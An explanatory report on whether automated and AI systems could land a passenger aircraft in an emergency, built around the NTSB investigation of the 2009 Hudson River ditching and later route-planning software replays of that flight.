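# Can AI land a passenger aircraft in an emergency? The evidence on automated and AI piloting

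## What an emergency in flight demands, and what would count as reliable

In automated flight, computers control an aircraft's path, speed and systems. Airlines rely on it heavily. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that airline pilots fly by hand for only a small part of total flight time, usually just the take-off and landing. Airliners still have two pilots, and much of the case for keeping them concerns emergencies. The best-known recent example is US Airways Flight 1549, whose crew ditched an Airbus A320 in the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds disabled both engines (ditching is a deliberate emergency landing on water). Whether software could do as well depends partly on what such an emergency requires of a pilot, and partly on how often the software would have to succeed to be reliable enough for an airliner.

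### The crew and the computers

At any moment, one of the two pilots is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments and systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. The pilots exchange the controls by a set routine so that both always know who has them. Under the FAA guidance, the pilot flying remains in control of the aircraft whether the automation is on or off.

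The autopilot moves the control surfaces to reach or hold a heading, altitude or rate of descent, and an autothrottle controls engine power. The flight management computer stores the route, calculates the horizontal and vertical path, and passes it to the autopilot. Pilots spend considerable effort reprogramming this computer. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and universities, drew on observers' records of normal flights and found that only one in ten was flown as the crew had first programmed it.

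In most recent airliners the pilot's stick no longer connects directly to the control surfaces. Instead, computers read the stick's movement or the autopilot's command and send electrical signals to actuators that move the surfaces. This is called fly-by-wire, and Airbus (2023) says it mainly arrived on the company's airliners with the A320 in 1988. Fly-by-wire made envelope protection possible, which is software that keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, pitch, bank, structural load and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle of attack is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a pilot pulls the stick fully back in an intact A320, the aircraft reaches the limit and stays there without stalling. Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents in the latest generation of airliners with such protection, although those aircraft differ from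 their predecessors in many other ways.

The protections survive any single system failure, but certain multiple failures remove some or all of them. The pilots' association AOPA describes the levels of protection on the A320. In "normal law", the everyday mode, every protection works. In "alternate law", the pitch and bank protections are lost, and a pilot can stall the aircraft. "Direct law" has no envelope protection, and below it is a mechanical backup, in which the crew steer with the rudder and a trim wheel. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* explains that the type of failure determines which level applies. The crew's workload rises at each level down, so some crews get the least help from the computers when their workload is highest.

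### Four tasks

In an emergency, a pilot or automated system must keep the aircraft under control, work out what has failed, choose where to land, and fly the touchdown. These tasks overlap and compete for attention. For the FAA, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) reviewed 20 pilots' reports and five accident investigations in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected*. They found that crews have trouble judging when to stop troubleshooting and start planning a diversion.

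Engineers automated control and touchdown for undamaged aircraft long ago. The autopilot handles control, and in an automatic landing it also flies the aircraft onto a suitable runway while the pilots supervise. The journalist Jon Kelvey, writing in *Aerospace America*, traces automatic landing to a 1937 demonstration by the US Army Air Corps with a Fokker aircraft and a radio signal from the ground. Regulators began to certify it only in the early 1970s. Today pilots must use it when cloud and visibility fall below certain limits, but it normally depends on radio beams from the runway and on an aircraft that responds as its designers expected.

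Computers detect faults and sound warnings, but the crew must interpret the warnings and work out what has failed. A wrong sensor reading can also cause errors in every system that uses it. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) describes a Boeing 757 in 1996 with a blocked pitot tube, the probe that measures airspeed. The autopilot received the false airspeed and commanded a nose-up attitude of 18 degrees, while the autothrottle cut engine power to a very low setting. The crew faced contradictory warnings. The autopilot itself had not failed, but it was applying its rules to a false airspeed, so automating control does not by itself solve the problem of control in an emergency.

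An airliner's crew also chooses where to land. The pilots pick an airport based on the weather, runway length, the state of the aircraft and how long it will stay in the air, and the flight management computer can then work out a route. Some smaller aircraft carry an emergency autoland system, which selects an airport and lands there without pilot action.

Burian and colleagues, summarising laboratory and field research, report that people under stress fix on a few cues and hold less in working memory. Stress also impairs mental arithmetic, such as working out the landing distance on a wet runway with reduced flaps, but well-practised hand movements hold up much better. It therefore does most harm to diagnosis and planning, the tasks that engineers have automated least. A machine that only flew well would take over work that crews can still do fairly well under stress, though it would also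 free their attention.

### With a checklist, with several, and with none

The PARC/CAST working group found aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. Most malfunctions have a checklist, so when a warning light comes on, the pilot monitoring turns to the right page and the flight continues.

Combinations of known failures are harder, because each checklist assumes that little else is wrong. In April 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore away from a Boeing 737 levelling off at 24,000 feet. According to Burian and colleagues, the crew estimated that they completed all or much of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes before they landed, largely from memory. One of the pilots had time to consult the written checklists only twice. The checklists covered the individual steps, but not the order in which to take them or which ones to leave out.

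An unanticipated emergency is a failure, or a combination of failures, that neither the designers nor the checklists provided for. On a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 in 2005, a software fault let the flight computers use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the manuals had no specific instructions for the upset that followed. In 2008, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power on final approach to Heathrow, which was unprecedented. The PARC/CAST working group cites both as cases in which pilots relied on their knowledge, skill and experience. Some of the people it interviewed thought such failures were becoming more common because modern cockpit electronics are so closely integrated that manufacturers cannot test every combination, though this was a concern they expressed and not a measured trend.

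Crews seem to handle emergencies much better when they have a good checklist and have practiced in a simulator. Burian and colleagues studied 107 reports that pilots and others had filed with a confidential NASA database. The people involved handled 19 of 22 "textbook" emergencies well. These were mostly single failures with good checklists and plenty of simulator practice behind them. Of the other 85 emergencies, they handled 6 well. That is not a survival rate, and most emergencies still end in a safe landing. People volunteer these reports, often because something went badly, and the researchers counted a case as poorly handled even if the checklist or somebody outside the cockpit caused the difficulty.

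Limited training helps explain the gap. *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2003), by the same researchers, reported that crews practised emergency procedures twice a year or less. In the simulator, they rarely, if ever, met an event with no checklist.

### Three sorts of machine

People who talk about a computer landing an aircraft may mean very different systems. Fixed-rule automation, such as an ordinary autopilot, follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Engineers can inspect and test each rule, but the rules cover only situations that somebody foresaw. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems and aviation safety at Stanford University, told CNN for *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace it* (2026) that existing cockpit automation works "within a narrowly defined scope".

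A learned controller moves the controls by a rule obtained from training on data or simulation. One example is the Intelligent Autopilot System of Haitham Baomar and Peter Bentley, which Kelvey describes. They recorded professional pilots flying a Boeing 787 simulator and used the recordings to train a neural network, a set of connected simple calculations whose numerical weights are adjusted during training. In simulated landings with crosswinds of 50 to 70 knots, the network held the glide path, while the standard autopilot kept disconnecting. This shows that the network can handle some conditions beyond those for which engineers wrote the older rules. But it was tested only in a simulator, and nobody can tell from the weights what it would do in an aircraft with, say, a damaged wing.

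A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, that reads instruments and acts through software tools or code it writes. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve such models on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated light-aircraft cockpit. The models could query gauges and operate controls such as switches and fuel selectors, but they acted as the pilot monitoring and never controlled the stick.

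Baomar and Bentley's network flies the aircraft but doesn't diagnose problems, and the language models do the reverse. We can therefore infer little about one from evidence about the other, and neither result bears on an emergency that requires all four tasks at once.

### Success in an emergency and accidents per hour

Reliability is the probability of success over a stated range of conditions. The conditions have to be stated because a landing system may be highly reliable on long, dry runways with working radio beams and useless everywhere else. For a passenger aircraft in an emergency, the natural definition of success is a landing that the people on board can survive.

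Average performance can also hide wide variation and rare, serious failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which borrows from safety-critical engineering, treats consistency from run to run as a separate requirement, alongside performance under disturbance, the ability to recognise likely failure, and a low risk of serious harm. Flight software that performs acceptably on average is still a problem if its behaviour varies widely. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so counting failures without considering their severity is also misleading.

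In aviation the word has two meanings that people often run together. One is a failure rate per flight hour, the form in which regulators set their limits. The other is the conditional success rate: the share of emergencies of a stated kind that end in a survivable landing. A simple formula connects them. If emergencies of some kind arise at a rate *r* per flight hour, and a fraction *p* of them end in a survivable landing, then

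fatal accidents per flight hour = *r* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose, for illustration, that an emergency arises once in 10 million flight hours, and that 90% of these emergencies are survived and the rest end in a fatal accident. This kind of emergency then adds one fatal accident per 100 million hours. That accident rate sounds very good, even though a 90% success rate sounds poor for a safety system, mainly because the emergency is so rare.

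If a new system raises survival from 90% to 99%, fatal accidents from this emergency fall from ten per billion hours to one. But the system is aboard every flight, including those with no emergency, and if its own faults cause more than nine fatal accidents per billion hours, passengers are worse off than before. Burian and colleagues describe a case in which automation made an emergency worse. In 1991, an MD-81 in Sweden took ice into its engines, which began to surge. An automatic thrust system then raised the power without the pilots' knowledge, which worsened the surging and contributed to the failure of both engines. Neither the pilots nor the airline had known that the system existed.

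Showing that a machine would do better than a crew requires knowing how often crews succeed in the same emergency, and for most emergencies nobody has that figure. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, a joint NASA and FAA simulator study, reports that little or no quantitative data exists on how many accidents crews avert. In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), the Air Line Pilots Association estimates that pilots intervene more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed, based on about 629,000 successful jet flights per accident and malfunctions on 20% of flights. Many of those malfunctions would have hurt nobody, so the estimate doesn't measure how many accidents pilots averted.

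Investigators document accidents at length, but almost nobody documents an emergency that a crew resolves safely. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) compare this to a problem the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the Second World War. Analysts had mapped the bullet holes on returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. Wald pointed out that the armour belonged where these aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident files have the opposite gap, because they leave out the successes. The often-repeated figure that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents therefore cannot show how a machine would compare with human pilots.

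A single successful landing is weak evidence of reliability. If one system survives a certain emergency 99 times in 100 and another survives it 50 times in 100, seeing one success favours the better system by a factor of only about two. The Hudson ditching proves that a crew could survive that emergency, but we can't infer from it whether nine crews in ten would have. A machine that repeated the feat once in a simulator would leave the same uncertainty.

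A single successful run can make a model look more reliable than it is. Yuan and colleagues gave each model every task three times. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs (159 of 219) but succeeded all three times on only 53.4% of tasks (39 of 73). Those 39 tasks account for 117 of the successes. The other 42 were spread over the remaining tasks, with at most two per task, so the model both succeeded and failed on at least 21 of the 73 emergencies. A failed run often meant an unfinished procedure rather than a lost aircraft, since two-thirds of the failures across all twelve models still achieved every critical goal.

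## The 2009 Hudson River ditching: what the investigation found

US Airways Flight 1549 left LaGuardia Airport in New York for Charlotte, North Carolina, on the afternoon of 15 January 2009, with 150 passengers and five crew. About two minutes after take-off it flew into a flock of Canada geese, and three and a half minutes later it ditched in the Hudson River. Everyone on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for nearly 16 months. Its report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), draws on the cockpit recording, flight data, crew interviews and simulator trials.

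The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had 19,663 flight hours, 4,765 of them on the A320. The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, had 15,643 hours but only 37 on the A320, for which he had qualified two weeks earlier. The two had first flown together three days before. Skiles was the pilot flying at take-off and Sullenberger the pilot monitoring.

### Three and a half minutes

| Time | Seconds after the strike | Event |
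|---|---|---|
| 15:27:11 | 0 | Geese hit the aircraft about 2,800 feet above the ground and 4.5 miles from LaGuardia. Both engines lose almost all thrust. |
| 15:27:18 | 7 | Sullenberger switches on the engine ignition. |
| 15:27:21 | 10 | He starts the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that drives a spare generator. |
| 15:27:23 | 12 | He takes the controls from Skiles. |
| 15:27:28 | 17 | He calls for the checklist for loss of thrust in both engines. |
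| 15:27:30 | 19 | The aircraft reaches its greatest height, about 3,060 feet, at 185 knots. |
| 15:27:33 | 22 | He makes a distress call and says he is turning back to LaGuardia. |
| 15:27:50 | 39 | Skiles begins the checklist. |
| 15:28:11 | 60 | Sullenberger turns down LaGuardia's runway 13 and says they may end up in the Hudson. |
| 15:28:50 | 99 | He doubts that he can reach any runway and asks about New Jersey, perhaps Teterboro Airport. |
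| 15:29:11 | 120 | He tells the cabin to brace for impact. |
| 15:29:25 | 134 | He rules out Teterboro, and three seconds later tells the controller they will be in the Hudson. |
| 15:29:45 | 154 | He calls for the flaps, at about 270 feet. |
| 15:30:43 | 212 | The aircraft touches down on the river. |

Sullenberger's first four actions took 17 seconds, but choosing a landing place took much longer. He first meant to return to LaGuardia. A minute after the bird strike, he doubted he could, and by then the aircraft was down to about 1,650 feet. The controller offered him three LaGuardia runways in turn. At 15:29:03 he agreed to try Teterboro, but gave it up 22 seconds later. He had 75 seconds of flight left when he told the controller that he was going into the river.

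The pilots divided the work almost without discussion. Sullenberger flew, spoke to the controller and looked for somewhere to land, while Skiles tried to restart the engines and later called out height and speed. As they worked, they received a traffic alert (the aircraft passed close above a helicopter), a wind-shear warning and 15 ground proximity alerts. Sullenberger told investigators that they had no time to talk through each decision and relied on watching and listening to each other. The NTSB judged their coordination excellent and counted it among the reasons people survived.

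### A checklist written for 20,000 feet

The airline's handbook had a checklist for the loss of both engines, but Airbus had designed it for a failure above 20,000 feet. The company reasoned that a double failure would most probably happen at high altitude, where airliners spend most of their time, and it had never considered a low-altitude version. At the average descent rate printed in the checklist, 1,600 feet per minute, a glide from 20,000 feet lasts about twelve minutes.

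The three-page checklist had three parts. Part 1 covered restarting the engines, part 2 what to do once a restart had worked or failed, and part 3 a forced landing or ditching. An early step in part 1 called for 300 knots, the best speed for restarting a stopped engine by letting the oncoming air spin it. Flight 1549 never exceeded 214 knots after the strike, and the pilots were too low to dive for more speed. Later steps were to wait 30 seconds, switch the engines off, wait another 30 seconds and switch them on again. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a review of the accident that Sullenberger helped prepare, counts nine of the fifteen steps in part 1 as done. The pilots never reached part 3, which called for setting the aircraft up for ditching before it descended through 3,000 feet, only 60 feet below the flight's peak altitude.

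Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines, but fuel was still burning in both. The geese, which weighed about eight pounds each, had broken parts inside the compressors, and nothing the pilots did could have restored thrust. The NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose such damage under time pressure. It also noted that no engine on the market could diagnose it for them, because the sensors and control computers could detect a problem but not identify the kind of damage.

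Software might have made a better diagnosis from the same data. In 1998, the US Navy and its partners began a project to identify bird damage using sensors that engines already carried. They demonstrated the method on a Navy jet engine before funding ran out. NASA started similar work on an airliner engine in 2002 and also stopped for lack of funds.

The cockpit computers gave little help with procedure either. For most failures, a screen in the A320 shows the fault and the actions to take. The loss of both engines was one of six exceptions, for which the airline told crews to use the paper handbook. Skiles said he recognised the exception at once because he had just finished his training.

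The airline's training had not covered a double engine failure at low altitude. In its simulator exercise, both engines failed at 25,000 feet, one always restarted, and the session usually ended between 8,000 and 10,000 feet. Pilots did not practise ditching in the simulator. None of the other A320 operators that the NTSB contacted trained crews for a low-altitude double failure either.

### What the captain did out of order

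Starting the auxiliary power unit was the eleventh step in part 1 of the checklist, two steps beyond the last one the crew reached. Sullenberger did it ten seconds after the strike, before he asked for the checklist. The NTSB found that this improved the outcome because it guaranteed electrical power and kept the flight controls in normal law, with every envelope protection working. If the crew had followed the steps in order, they would have lost those protections before touchdown.

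The flight data suggest that the unit mattered most in roughly the last minute of the flight. Each engine drives a generator that needs the engine's core to turn at about 54% of its rated speed or more. The left core was still turning at 83% when Skiles switched that engine off at 15:29:27 to try a restart, but ten seconds later it was down to 39%. The left generator was probably supplying nothing from then on, and the right engine was in worse condition.

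Sullenberger drew on his knowledge of how the aircraft's systems depend on one another when he started the auxiliary power unit. A programmer could easily automate this with a rule that starts the unit if both engines lose thrust. The people who wrote the procedure made it the eleventh step because they had in mind a crew with twelve minutes.

### An irrevocable choice

Sullenberger told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice". If he had used his height to turn towards the runway, he could no longer have reached the river. Before committing himself, he needed to be sure that he could land neither short of the runway nor too far along it, line up with it and stay on it, and touch down gently enough not to collapse the landing gear and start a fire. He judged Teterboro too far away for his height and speed. He thought the Hudson was the only other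 place long, smooth and wide enough to land.

If falling short over a city would kill nearly everyone on board, heading for a runway is the better choice only when the chance of reaching it and landing safely is greater than the chance of surviving a ditching. The risk to people on the ground means the chance of a safe runway landing must be higher still. Sullenberger could not calculate either probability. According to the FAA, the crew had only their skill, experience and training to judge whether the aircraft could glide to an airport. Researchers have since used software to make that calculation.

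The NTSB tried to measure *q*. In April 2009 its investigators, with members from Airbus, US Airways, the pilots' union and the French accident investigation bureau, ran trials at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. They programmed the simulators with the wind, temperature, weight and flight path of the real flight up to the loss of thrust. Pilots then made 20 attempts to reach a runway, and the investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. In the remaining 15, the pilots turned for an airport at once, and they landed successfully in eight (53%). They succeeded in two of six attempts on LaGuardia's runway 22, five of seven on its runway 13, and one of two at Teterboro.

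The investigators also tried one return to runway 13 after a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a crew would need to recognise the problem and decide what to do. That attempt failed. The NTSB does not say outright whether the delayed run is one of the 15. If it is one of the seven attempts on runway 13, then five of the six immediate turns to that runway succeeded, and eight of 14 immediate turns overall. If it was an extra run, the published figures cover only immediate turns. The often-quoted 53% success rate may therefore include one delayed turn, though the difference is small.

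These trials overstated the chances of a return. The pilots had been fully briefed on the manoeuvre, knew the engines would fail, and had no lives at risk if they missed the runway. They also turned at once, whereas the real crew had to recognise the problem and decide what to do. Fifteen attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. If the attempts were independent and shared one underlying success rate, that rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

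The single delayed attempt is even weaker evidence. If the delay made no difference and pilots still had a five-in-seven chance of success on runway 13, one attempt would fail two times in seven. A better reason to believe that delay matters is that the aircraft was heading away from LaGuardia, and in 35 seconds at 200 knots it would cover nearly two nautical miles while losing height.

In May 2010 CBS News' *NTSB* quoted Airbus's assessment that a landing on runway 13 was "technically feasible" but that the river "seems the most appropriate decision". The NTSB concluded that ditching offered the highest probability of survival. In the trials, nearly half the attempts to return failed even when pilots lost no time, so a quick decision alone would not have made a return safe. The trials support the NTSB's conclusion if the chance of surviving the river was better than about even, which is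 plausible for calm water in daylight, though nobody has measured it.

### A touchdown gentler than a normal landing

Airbus had certified the A320 for ditching, which is optional for an airliner. The company relied largely on more than 200 tests with scale models of two other aircraft of similar shape. Engineers concluded from these tests that the fuselage was most likely to stay intact if the aircraft touched down with its landing gear up, its nose 11° above the horizon, and its flight path 0.5° below the horizontal. Airbus checked the structure's strength for a path twice as steep, which gave a descent rate of 3.5 feet per second.

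Flight 1549 came down much harder. At touchdown the aircraft was travelling at 125 knots, or about 211 feet per second, on a path 3.4° below the horizontal, so it was descending at 211 × sin 3.4° = 12.5 feet per second. The average water pressure on the fuselage was about double the certification value. The structure under the rear cabin collapsed and water came in, which made the rear exits and their rafts unusable. A beam punctured the cabin floor and injured a flight attendant.

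The investigators ran a second set of trials to find out whether another pilot could have hit the target. The pilots began 1,500 feet above the river at 200 knots, close to the real aircraft's height and speed a minute after the strike. Two of their 14 attempts produced poor data. The other 12 were split equally between three settings of the flaps and slats, which extend from the wing to give more lift at low speed. In 11 of the 12, the aircraft met the water on a path between 1.5° and 3.6° below the horizontal, steeper than the target. Some pilots did about as badly as Sullenberger even though they expected the failure and knew how important it was to keep up their speed.

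An Airbus test pilot flew the one exception, touching down at 0.2°. He came in fast, used the radar altimeter to level off a few feet above the water, and let the aircraft slow down until it settled. An aircraft that close to the surface gets some extra lift, known as ground effect. His attempt shows that a shallow touchdown without engines is physically possible, at least in a simulator, but the pilot has to save enough speed for it during the descent.

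The same trials included ordinary landings on a LaGuardia runway, in which the aircraft touched down on a path between 0.8° and 1.3° below the horizontal. The ditching standard therefore required a gentler touchdown than a normal landing, on a surface with few visual cues to height. Airbus's calculations had also assumed working engines. Neither Airbus nor the regulators had checked whether a pilot could meet the standard without them, and the NTSB named the FAA's approval as a contributing cause of the damage. Most of the difficulty came from the task itself, so a more skilful crew could have overcome only part of it.

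### The flight computers in the last 150 feet

Low speed led to the steep touchdown. With the flaps up, the aircraft would have glided farthest at about 223 knots. Sullenberger believed he had held that speed until he was ready to extend the flaps, but the flight data show he was well below it for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed pilots normally select, which is about 1.23 times the stalling speed. An aircraft needs speed for the flare, in which the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to workload and stress, which had narrowed Sullenberger's attention to the flight path.

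At that speed, the A320's stall protection activated. In normal flight, pulling back on the stick commands the nose to pitch up. Beyond a certain angle of attack, the stick's position instead commands a particular angle, up to a fixed maximum that was 17.5° with Sullenberger's flap setting. Airbus simulated the last 300 feet and found that the aircraft was in this mode from 150 feet down to the water. Sullenberger began pulling back at about 100 feet and had the stick fully back for the last two seconds.

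The aircraft nevertheless hit the water at an angle of attack between 13° and 14°, about 3.5° short of the limit. Below 100 feet, the computers had weakened the captain's nose-up commands. The protection includes a feature that damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly climbs and loses speed, then dives and regains it. This damping is useful at altitude, but just above the river it held the nose lower than the captain commanded.

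The FAA writes that the protection "inhibited the flare" and that the pilots did not know it could do so, because Airbus training did not mention it. The NTSB noted the lost margin but also credited the protection with letting Sullenberger pull the stick all the way back without risk of a stall. It attributed the hard touchdown to low airspeed and asked for better pilot training, but did not call for software changes. The FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* lists all 44 of the board's findings, none of which estimates how much softer the landing would have been with the full 17.5° available.

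Another automated system, the ground proximity system, probably made the low speed harder to notice. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground proximity alerts take priority over it, and they sounded repeatedly as the aircraft neared the water. The separate ditching checklist had a step to switch these alerts off. Airbus left that step out when it merged the ditching procedure into the double-engine-failure checklist, though the crew would not have reached it anyway.

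Each of these rules makes sense for the situations its designers had in mind. If an aircraft with working engines is about to hit a hillside, the terrain warning should take priority over the others. But this crew, descending to a river without power, already knew they were about to reach the surface and needed to hear about their speed. The fixed-rule automation protected the aircraft from a stall, but it masked the speed warning and weakened the flare. It probably helped overall, because a stall at 100 feet would have been far worse than a hard touchdown, but nobody has tested this. The writer William Langewiesche gives the fly-by-wire system part of the credit in his book about the flight. Phelps reports in *Famous Name in Aviation Literature Addresses Hudson Ditching* that Skiles only shrugged when asked whether the system had helped.

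### Daylight, calm water and ferries

The NTSB attributed the success of the ditching mostly to "a series of fortuitous circumstances". Visibility was ten miles. A weather station in Central Park had reported the cloud base at 3,700 feet half an hour earlier, so the aircraft probably stayed below the cloud throughout and the crew could see the river. The water was calm, which mattered a great deal. In 1974 tank tests with a model of a similar airliner, landing against the swell always broke open the fuselage, and landing parallel to it did so in seven of ten runs.

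The aircraft also happened to carry equipment for long flights over water, though the rules did not require it on this route. About 64 people used the forward escape slides, which doubled as rafts. Only two of the 155 on board had put on life vests before touchdown. The river was about 5°C, cold enough that the shock of immersion can kill within minutes. But the first ferry arrived within three minutes and six more within ten. The FAA says rescuers had everyone out within 20 minutes of the ditching. Five people were seriously injured.

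Whoever was flying controlled none of this, apart from choosing a stretch of river with boats nearby. This affects any comparison with a machine, because survival depended on the hull, the rafts and the ferries as well as on the landing. If a system had made the same touchdown on a dark night in rough water, many of the passengers could have died, while even a worse landing that afternoon might have killed nobody.

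### Evidence from one landing

Investigators had recordings of nearly every second of Flight 1549, so they could see which actions helped. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit by drawing on his knowledge of the systems, turned down runways the controller offered, and left the checklist unfinished when time ran out. He had to decide what to prioritize without a procedure that fit the situation. His decisions are good evidence that experienced people can handle situations their instructions do not cover.

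The recordings also show that Sullenberger lost track of his airspeed under pressure. He later remembered it as better than it was. Ordinary autopilots have been able to hold a set speed for decades. Automatic speed control that still worked in a glide might have let the crew reach the river with more energy for the flare, while the captain still chose where to land. The investigators did not test this.

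Pariès notes in *Lessons from (the) Hudson* that very few controlled airliner ditchings have been documented, so past cases can't show how often other crews would succeed. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the safety board, argued in a separate statement that this was a forced landing on water rather than a ditching, because 75 seconds was not enough time to plan a ditching.

Regulators have since addressed some of the problems this crew faced. A 2020 European rule requires large aircraft to be designed so that a pilot can flare for a landing or a ditching without exceptional skill after all engines have failed. For new designs and major changes, the FAA now expects restart procedures that cover the failure of both engines at low altitude. Engineers can also write the Hudson scenario into software or use it to train an automated controller. A machine that succeeds in a replay of Flight 1549 today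 is therefore solving a well-known problem, and its success would be weak evidence that it could handle an emergency its designers had not anticipated.

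## Route-planning software tested on the Hudson emergency

Sullenberger had to judge by eye whether he could glide back to LaGuardia. A computer can calculate this from the aircraft's position, height, heading and speed, the wind, and a list of runways. The A320's computers held most of this information in 2009, but *Emergency Landing Automation Aids* (2010), by Ella Atkins, reports that no airliner of the time had software to turn it into a landing plan. Atkins and her colleagues had written such a program in 2004 and 2005 for aircraft that lose all thrust. After the accident, she ran it on the recorded flight data, changing only the performance figures to match the A320. This was a fairer test than most replays of famous accidents because the program had not been designed around Flight 1549.

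### From a position to a landing plan

Atkins's planner is fixed-rule automation. It first projects the aircraft's best glide in the main compass directions, allowing for wind, to outline the ground within reach. It then lists the runways inside that outline and drops any that are too short or too narrow.

The remaining runways get a score made up of eight ratings, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.15 × (length + width + landing aids + margin) + 0.10 × (headwind + low crosswind + surface + repair facilities)

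The margin is the distance between the runway and the edge of the glide range. A headwind counts in a runway's favour because it lowers the aircraft's ground speed.

The planner starts with the highest-scoring option and looks for the shortest route the aircraft could fly. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Dubins worked out the shortest path between two points for a vehicle that must start and finish in given directions and cannot turn more tightly than a certain radius. A Dubins path usually consists of a turn, a straight line and another turn. Each turn can go left or right, so there are four versions to compare.

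Finally, the planner calculates how much height the aircraft would lose along the path. If the aircraft would reach the ground too early, the planner moves on to the next runway. If it would arrive too high, the planner lengthens the final approach or adds an S-shaped detour.

### The cost of turning round

The radius of a turn depends on speed and bank angle:

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan *φ*)

Here *V* is the airspeed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* the bank angle. Because the speed is squared, a modest increase in speed makes the turn much wider. At 35° of bank, the radius is about 0.53 nautical miles at 160 knots and 0.92 at 210 knots.

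Banking also steepens the glide, because some of the wing's lift pulls the aircraft sideways. *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies* (Paul, Hole and colleagues, 2017) accounts for this by multiplying the straight glide ratio by the cosine of the bank angle. Atkins assumed that the A320 would glide 2.5 nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of height lost, a ratio of about 15.2 to 1. In a 35° bank, the ratio falls to about 12.4 to 1.

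About 20 seconds after the bird strike, Flight 1549 was at 3,026 feet, about five nautical miles north of LaGuardia and still flying away from it. The table gives a rough estimate of what it would have had left after turning around, assuming still air and the same glide ratio at both speeds.

| Airspeed | Turn radius (nautical miles) | Length of half-turn (nautical miles) | Height lost in half-turn (feet) | Straight glide remaining (nautical miles) |
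|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 knots | 0.53 | 1.67 | 820 | 5.5 |
| 210 knots | 0.92 | 2.88 | 1,410 | 4.0 |

On these figures the aircraft just reaches the airport if it turns at 160 knots and falls a mile short at 210.

Delay reduced the aircraft's margin for reaching the airport by about a nautical mile over the next eight seconds. The aircraft flew almost 0.4 nautical miles farther from the airport and lost 237 feet of altitude, enough to glide another 0.6 nautical miles.

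### Two reruns of the flight

Atkins ran the planner on recorded positions four seconds apart. She assumed no thrust, a speed of 160 knots, turns at 35° of bank and a steady wind of 13.4 knots from the north-west. LaGuardia has two crossing strips, each usable in both directions. Runways are numbered by compass heading in tens of degrees, so runways 13 and 31 are opposite directions of the same strip. An aircraft landing on runway 31 would have flown almost straight into the wind, so that runway scored highest, at 0.99. Runway 13 scored 0.90, runway 4 0.86 and runway 22 0.84.

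Four seconds after the starting point, *t*, the planner found a route to runway 31. At *t*+8 it could no longer find a route to runway 31 but found one to runway 13. At *t*+12 it found a route only to runway 22, with little margin, and at *t*+16 it found none. It computed each plan in less than a second on an ordinary PC.

Her abstract puts the deadline at about sixteen seconds after the bird strike, but her calculations measure time from the moment of greatest height. By the NTSB's times, the aircraft reached that height about 19 seconds after the strike, so the last successful plan would have begun at about 31 seconds and the first failed one at about 35. Paul and colleagues list the same positions but measure time from the moment the captain said "birds". They put the greatest height at 16 seconds, the last success at 28 and the first failure at 32. The positions are four seconds apart,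 which may explain the three-second difference between the two sets of times. In both, the runways stayed within calculated reach for nearly twice as long as the abstract suggests.

Paul and colleagues, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, used a faster glide of 225 knots and tried bank angles of 20°, 30° and 45°. They tested glide ratios of 17.25 to 1, from a published estimate for an A320 without thrust, and 19 to 1, from their own simulator. The table uses Paul and colleagues' timeline for both studies. It shows the runway Atkins's planner chose and every runway that Paul and colleagues' program found the aircraft could reach.

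| Seconds after "birds" | Atkins, 15.2 to 1 | Paul and colleagues, 17.25 to 1 | Paul and colleagues, 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 12 | – | 13, 22 | 13, 22, 31 |
| 16 | – | 13, 22 | 13, 22 |
| 20 | 31 | 13, 22 | 13, 22 |
| 24 | 13 | 13, 22 | 13, 22 |
| 28 | 22 | 13 | 13, 22 |
| 32 | none | none | 13, 22 |
| 36 | – | – | 13 |
| 40 | – | – | none |

The 36-second result may be wrong. The latitude printed for that position would put the aircraft just south of LaGuardia, when it was well to the north. The latitude is probably missing a digit, but if the program used the printed figure, the result is wrong.

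The two studies found roughly the same deadline but different reachable runways. At 28 seconds, Atkins's planner could reach only runway 22, while Paul and colleagues' planner, using a glide ratio of 17.25 to 1, could reach only runway 13. Atkins's planner also found a route to runway 31 at 20 seconds, but Paul and colleagues' planner could not reach that runway even at four seconds with a better glide ratio.

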